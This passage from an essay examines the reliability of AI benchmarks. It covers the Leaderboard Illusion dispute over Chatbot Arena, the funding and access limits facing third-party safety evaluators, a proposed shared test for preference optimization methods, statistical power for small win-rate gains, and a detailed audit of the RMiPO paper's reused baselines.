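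The two sides disagree widely on the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in its simulation, but elsewhere gives about 50 points for twenty. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The identical copies allow a rough check. Their 95% intervals were about ±21 points, so the standard error was about 10.7. Assuming independent errors, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 2.0 × 10.7 = 21 points. That is nearly twice LMArena's figure and a fifth of the simulation's largest. The gain would be smaller with more votes per copy.

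LMArena also argues that the inflation fades as new votes come in. How quickly it fades depends on whether the old votes still count. If a provider picks a version because its first 2,000 votes happened to be favorable, and those votes stay in its score, another 2,000 only halve the inflation. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes, but only for providers that tested more than ten versions at once.

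On fairness, LMArena says its rules have been public since March 2024 and any provider may test as many versions as its capacity allows. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. In an earlier reply, it stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. The blogger Simon Willison found that reply disappointing because it skipped the paper's main point. Publishing only the released model's score doesn't help if the provider chose that model because it scored well.

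Cohere has a stake in the dispute because it competes on the leaderboard. Its researchers began the study after noticing that their model appeared less often than those of bigger companies. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies is simple enough for others to repeat.

### What the prompts are worth

Companies also collect the prompts that Arena's visitors send to their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that open models account for 40.9%, and that the paper's figure of 8.8% leaves many of them out. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as open, since the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models and adding the open-weight ones gives 38.6%.

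Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat themselves. In one sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January. To measure the advantage, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data:

| Share of training data from Arena | Arena-Hard (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

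LMArena rightly objects that Arena-Hard uses a judge model and a fixed set of prompts, so the table doesn't show how many human votes a model trained on the data would win. The Arena-Hard result still matters for preference optimization, because SimPO and many papers on competing methods report scores on that benchmark, and a team could double its score there just by changing the training data.

Readers of a leaderboard can't see how many versions of a model a provider tried. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, Yang and Chen calculated how many it would take for a lead to stop being statistically significant. A third-place model's lead is no longer significant if its provider tried just three versions, but another lead, of about three standard errors, remained significant after every correction they show. The method assumes that the provider had a fixed set of versions, so it doesn't cover a team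 that keeps adjusting its model in response to its scores.

All eight computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) doubted that leaderboards were trustworthy but still used them as a rough guide.

### Who tests for safety, and who pays

Government institutes, industry consortia such as MLCommons and non-profits such as METR run outside safety tests. These organisations work under tighter limits than their names might suggest. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

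Third-party tests don't fully solve the problem, partly because independent auditors have limited access. They typically see only what any paying customer sees, and companies rarely let them examine training data or code, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Checking a claim about a new training method also requires the model as it was before that training, so this access is not enough.

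The institutes of nine countries and the European Union form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network now concentrates on how to measure AI systems well, and its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a member, asks evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to state which risks a test covers and what kind of user it represents. It favours openness but would withhold some material, such as data on biological weapons and details of jailbreaks, partly to keep it out of training data. UK AISI summarizes this advice along with a French paper on how to set priorities when time, computing power and access are short. Withholding dangerous items seems sensible, but outsiders then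 have to trust the institute's scoring, much as they had to trust FrontierMath's answer key.

Companies decide when to invite outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a company's own findings or add expertise "where appropriate". At a workshop reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence said that the usual practice is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

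Money is scarce too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. Evaluators would then depend on the industry as a whole rather than on a single client. The fund might also encourage them to use the same tests. In their survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban found no broad safety protocol that anyone had applied consistently across the leading models.

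### A shared test for preference optimization

Third parties can test preference optimization methods more easily than they can audit a company's newest model. Researchers mostly work with open models, which an outside body can train and run on its own computers, so the test prompts needn't pass through the servers of a company with a stake in the results. Teams could submit training code, and the organizers would train and score the models. No such test appears to exist yet, but the evidence on DPO and its successors suggests what it would need.

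The organizers would give every team the same SFT models and preference pairs. Better pairs alone raised SimPO's score by almost 10 points in one experiment, so a test that let teams bring their own data would mostly compare data. The organizers would also need to include at least three base models, since whether SimPO or DPO scores higher depends on the base model.

Every method would get the same number of tuning runs on a public set of development prompts. The inventors would choose the search range for their own method, and somebody who wants DPO to do well should choose DPO's. As in the specimen plan, the organizers would widen a range if the best setting lay at its edge. This takes a lot of compute. Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison used about 80 GPU-days per method.

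Several judge models from different companies would score the answers, and their results would be reported separately, because a judge may favour answers that resemble its own. At least one should be an open model run on the organizers' computers, since using a commercial judge would reveal every secret prompt to the company that owns it. Judge models aren't enough on their own, since the same answer given to every prompt was able to top AlpacaEval 2. The test also needs questions with correct answers, unseen safety items, which Tülu 3 lacked, and a person who reads a sample of the output.

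Each team would get one or two scored submissions per round, so it would have little opportunity to pick the luckiest. The organizers would publish every score, and nobody could withdraw one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends the same rule for Chatbot Arena, along with a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time.

The organizers would need to replace the prompts on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months. They would publish the retired set so that others could find its errors, and run DPO and the current leader on both the old and new sets to link the scores. Sponsors should see the prompts no earlier than anyone else. Epoch AI now follows a similar rule for the programs that check solutions in its collection of open problems. According to its *FrontierMath* page, it offers access for a fee, on the same terms for everyone and never exclusively. A high fee could still shut out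 university teams.

Each new set should also have some new writers, because the same people will probably keep overlooking the same failures even when they write new prompts.

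## What should a paper report, and how can a reader check it?

Until somebody runs a shared test, readers have to judge most new methods by what their inventors report. The best-known reporting standard in machine learning is the checklist that NeurIPS requires with every submission. Authors answer 16 questions with yes, no or "n/a", and the answers appear with the published paper.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models, lists many alternative standards. One is REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for scientific research that uses machine learning. Authors who follow it describe their tuning, justify their baselines and give uncertainty estimates. The audit also introduces VERSIO-AI, which deals with models that change every few weeks. BetterBench, another standard, is a set of quality criteria for benchmarks. It can help a reader judge a benchmark, but not how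 a paper tuned its baselines.

In its paper checklist, NeurIPS asks authors to explain how they chose their settings, how much computing each experiment took, and whether the whole project took more, for example because of failed experiments. A team that had discarded nine variants would have to reveal this to answer honestly. But no question covers whether the baseline got as much tuning as the new method, so a team that tried twelve settings of its own method and three of DPO could still answer yes to every question.

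*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, comes closer to addressing unfair baselines. Evaluators who use it state which choices of data, prompts, scoring and temperature make a comparison fair, and how the set-up could have affected the ranking. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, where the natural baseline is human performance. Developers who follow it report that baseline and explain how the human test differed from the AI's.

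The NeurIPS checklist has no question about metric definitions. Solanke proposes that every benchmark come with a registry that gives each metric's exact meaning, the type of judge, the rule for combining scores and any departure from the standard definition. Such a registry would have made it much easier to notice that "safety score" means different things in different benchmarks.

The NeurIPS checklist is most detailed on uncertainty. Authors who report error bars should explain how they calculated them, whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error, and which source of variation the bars capture. *STREAM* also includes the number of evaluation runs in its reporting criteria. Authors can still answer "no" to the NeurIPS question about error bars if they justify it, for instance by saying that error bars would take too much computing.

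None of the 16 questions is about conflicts of interest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats undisclosed conflicts as a threat to a study's validity, for example when researchers' jobs or funding depend on showing that AI works. In preference optimization, the most common conflict is that researchers test their own method, which needs no disclosure because readers can already see it.

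### Disclosure and correctness

Full disclosure helps readers find a paper's errors, but it doesn't prevent them. The SimPO paper, published at NeurIPS, reports search ranges for every method and error bars in an appendix. Results from Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the SimPO paper's search for DPO's best setting was still too narrow.

Yu and colleagues provide a smaller example in their estimates of how often a model would fail in real use. For violence and extremism, the reported failure rate of 19.4% and 0.79% share of real queries give about 1.5 failures per 1,000 queries, but their table lists 11.5. For sexual content, 15.2% and 5.93% give 9.0, but the table lists 1.2. The two results look roughly swapped, which reverses the order of the two risks. Readers can find this discrepancy only because the paper includes the inputs to the estimates.

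There is little direct evidence on whether checklists change what authors do. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistics to compare results, although all came from leading conferences. That suggests existing requirements aren't enough, but it doesn't show what authors would have done without them. In psychology, preregistering plans that nobody reviewed hardly changed the share of positive results, so a checklist probably works better if reviewers compare the answers with the paper.

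### How many prompts a small gain needs

At a win rate of 50% on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 805}$, or about 1.8 points. For the difference between two models with similar scores, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their results on the same prompts. If the results are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. At a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 1.8.

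The correlation helps because only prompts on which one model wins and the other loses can show which is better. With two evenly matched models and a correlation of 0.5, the outcomes differ on about a quarter of the prompts, or 201 of 805. A 2-point lead then means that one model won about 109 of these and the other 93, which could easily be luck. Readers need the verdicts on every prompt to do this calculation, so papers should publish them.

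The number of prompts needed to detect a true gain of $\delta$ is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $p$ is the win rate, 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real (its power). A 2-point gain at a correlation of 0.5 requires $7.84 \times 0.25 / 0.02^2$, or 4,900 prompts.

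| True gain (points) | Prompts, correlation 0 | Prompts, correlation 0.5 | Prompts, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,200 | 19,600 | 7,840 |
| 2 | 9,800 | 4,900 | 1,960 |
| 3 | 4,360 | 2,180 | 870 |
| 5 | 1,570 | 780 | 310 |

With AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, a team has about a 20% chance of detecting a true 2-point gain. If it does, the measured gain will be exaggerated, because a lead has to reach about 3.5 points to be significant.

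These numbers are somewhat pessimistic for AlpacaEval 2, whose judge outputs probabilities instead of plain wins and losses. For DPO on Llama-3-Instruct, the SimPO paper gives an error of 1.4 points for the raw win rate, where the simple formula gives 1.7. A reduction of that size would cut the required number of prompts by about a third. Length-controlled win rates can have even smaller errors. Gorbatovski and colleagues' interval for DPO on Llama 3.1 8B implies an error of about 0.8 points, roughly half the formula's value.

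### Why more prompts can't replace more training runs

All of this concerns two finished models. If a paper claims only that one particular model beats another, uncertainty about the prompts may be enough. But a claim that one *method* beats another also covers models that the team didn't train, and the same method gives somewhat different models with different random seeds. With $k$ runs of each method and a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the standard error becomes

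$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}^2 + \frac{2s^2}{k}}$$

In Li's experiments on school maths, DPO's scores varied by 2.3 points between runs. If runs vary by only 1 point, and a paper uses 4,900 prompts and one run of each method, this variation raises the standard error of the difference between methods from 0.7 to 1.6 points. The chance of detecting a 2-point gain falls from 80% to 24%. Even an unlimited number of prompts would leave a standard error of 1.4 points. Five runs of each method, with the original 4,900 prompts, would reduce it to 0.95 points and raise the chance of detection to about 55%.

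### An audit for preference optimization papers

A reader can check most papers in an hour or two with these questions:

1. Who built the test? If it is public, look up what the baselines scored in other papers.
2. Did the team alter the metric? Read the scoring rule, not just the benchmark's name.
3. How did the team tune the baseline? Count the settings for each method and see whether the baseline's best value lies at the edge of its range.
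4. How many training runs and metrics are there? Compare the full results with the ones in the abstract.
5. Which model was the judge? Look for the exact version, and check whether a related model labelled the training data.
6. Was any test unseen? It doesn't count if the team used its scores while developing the method.
7. Who has rerun the method? Later papers by its inventors don't count.

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, introduced a method called RMiPO that makes a good test case. It uses SimPO's loss but sets a separate target margin for each pair of answers. To do so, it measures how much more likely each answer becomes when the model sees the prompt. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" is likely with or without the prompt, so it gets little credit. If $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's advantage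 on this measure, the margin is

$$\gamma = 0.3 + 1.3\,e^{-\max(0,\,\Delta)}$$

The margin is 1.6 when the preferred answer's advantage $\Delta$ is 0, 0.78 when it is 1, and close to 0.3 when it is large. Training therefore pushes harder on pairs whose answers the model can't yet tell apart.

The abstract promises "consistently superior performance over existing methods". These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

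| Starting model | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) | Best rival (%) | RMiPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 22.4 (SimPER) | 22.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 37.8 (SimPER) | 38.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 26.0 (ε-DPO) | 25.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 48.5 (SimPER) | 49.1 |

RMiPO leads DPO by 7 to 11 points, more than three standard errors in every row even if the results are uncorrelated. Against the best rival, it scores higher twice and lower twice, and the four differences average zero. By the formula above, confirming its largest lead there, 0.6 points, would take more than 50,000 prompts. Liao and colleagues concede in the text that RMiPO sometimes falls slightly behind SimPER.

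### The tests and the metrics

AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and the six tests with correct answers are all public. Liao and colleagues left out Arena-Hard, which the SimPO paper had used, possibly for an innocent reason such as cost. On the six tests, RMiPO averaged 2.0 points higher than DPO with Mistral-Instruct and 1.4 points higher with Llama-3-Instruct.

Even on a public test, scores from different papers may not be comparable. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) and the later paper by Liao and colleagues share an author, but they rank SimPO and DPO in opposite order on IFEval with Mistral-Instruct. *SimPER* reports 37.5 for SimPO and 22.9 for DPO, while Liao and colleagues report 46.9 for SimPO and 51.8 for DPO. The two teams may have formatted the prompts or counted correct answers differently, but neither paper explains the reversal.

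The safety result depends on a custom metric. Both papers report "win rates" on Anthropic's dialogue data. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with the preferred ones in the data. According to their appendix, Liao and colleagues instead measured how far the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, which doesn't require the model to write an answer. RMiPO's average of 64.8%, against DPO's 61.8%, is therefore weak evidence that RMiPO makes the model's own answers safer.

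### The baseline

Liao and colleagues write that "we conduct extensive tuning" for each baseline, but they almost certainly reused published figures. All 72 scores in their main table for DPO, SimPO and four other older methods are identical to those in the 2024 SimPO paper. Fresh training runs would be very unlikely to match every score to the decimal, especially as the models sample their answers at random. The earlier paper also got two of its SimPO results with a $\beta$ of 2.5, which isn't among the values Liao and colleagues list.

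Reusing scores is reasonable if researchers disclose it and the conditions match, but here the training data may differ. For the Instruct models, the SimPO team generated new answers and ranked them with a reward model, while Liao and colleagues' appendix describes only the original UltraFeedback pairs. A difference in data can easily account for a gap of this size. In the SimPO paper, better labels alone raised DPO's score on Llama-3-Instruct from 40.3% to 48.2%, almost RMiPO's score.

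Copying can also spread mistakes. The SimPO paper gives CPO's win rate on Llama-3-Base as 10.8% in one table and 12.3% in another, and both later papers repeat the 10.8%. For Mistral-Instruct, Xiao and colleagues list the same scores for DPO and SimPO on four tests in a row. These are SimPO's scores from the earlier paper. If the table had used DPO's own scores, DPO would have narrowly beaten SimPER on two of the four tests.

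The reused DPO scores are probably also too low. Liao and colleagues found that DPO did relatively well only at a $\beta$ of 0.01, the lowest value they tried, but they didn't test lower ones. When Gorbatovski and colleagues did, DPO reached at least 22.5% on Mistral-Base and 26.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. RMiPO scored 22.3% on the same Mistral model and 25.2% on the slightly older Llama 3. RMiPO might also have done better in that pipeline, so this doesn't show that DPO is as good. But the paper shows only that RMiPO beats DPO as another team tuned it in 2024.

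One of the paper's experiments suggests that much of the lead doesn't come from the new idea. Without the schedule that adjusts the margin, the method still scored 37.2% on Mistral-Instruct and 47.2% on Llama-3-Instruct, well above DPO and SimPO. Adding the schedule raised those scores by only 0.9 and 1.9 points.

### Runs, judge and unseen tests

The paper doesn't report error bars or the number of seeds, although it claims that limits on the margin make the method robust across seeds. DPO's scores in two of the paper's tables hint at how much results can vary. The second table compares methods without length normalization, which ordinary DPO never had, so DPO should score about the same in both. It does on Llama-3-Instruct, with 40.3% and 40.2%, but on Mistral-Instruct it scores 26.8% in one table and 20.3% in the other.

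More runs would have been practical. Training took about 6.75 hours for RMiPO, 6.92 for SimPER and nearly 8 for DPO on four GPUs, so four extra runs of each on one model would have taken less than four days on the same machine. The abstract's claim of a 15% time saving holds against DPO, but SimPO was faster than RMiPO, at 6.17 hours.

Liao and colleagues name GPT-4 as the judge for MT-Bench but don't name one for AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4 also rated the UltraFeedback answers. All the chat tests had already influenced the team's method, RMiPO. The team used MT-Bench scores to decide which setting RMiPO should adjust, and it borrowed the range of margins from SimPO, whose developers had found that range by tuning on AlpacaEval 2.

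The paper does well to link to its code, list its search ranges, test each part of the method separately and report results for other limits on the margin. The widest range raised the win rate on Llama-3-Instruct from 49.1% to 50.4%, but Liao and colleagues kept the lower figure as their main result. A narrower range gave 48.3%, slightly below SimPER, so the lead over SimPER depends on this setting, although the paper describes the method as insensitive to it.

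None of the independent comparisons of DPO's successors includes RMiPO. The most useful rerun would use the public code to train DPO on exactly the same pairs with a $\beta$ of 0.003, 0.005 and 0.01. This would take about a day for one starting model on a machine like the team's.
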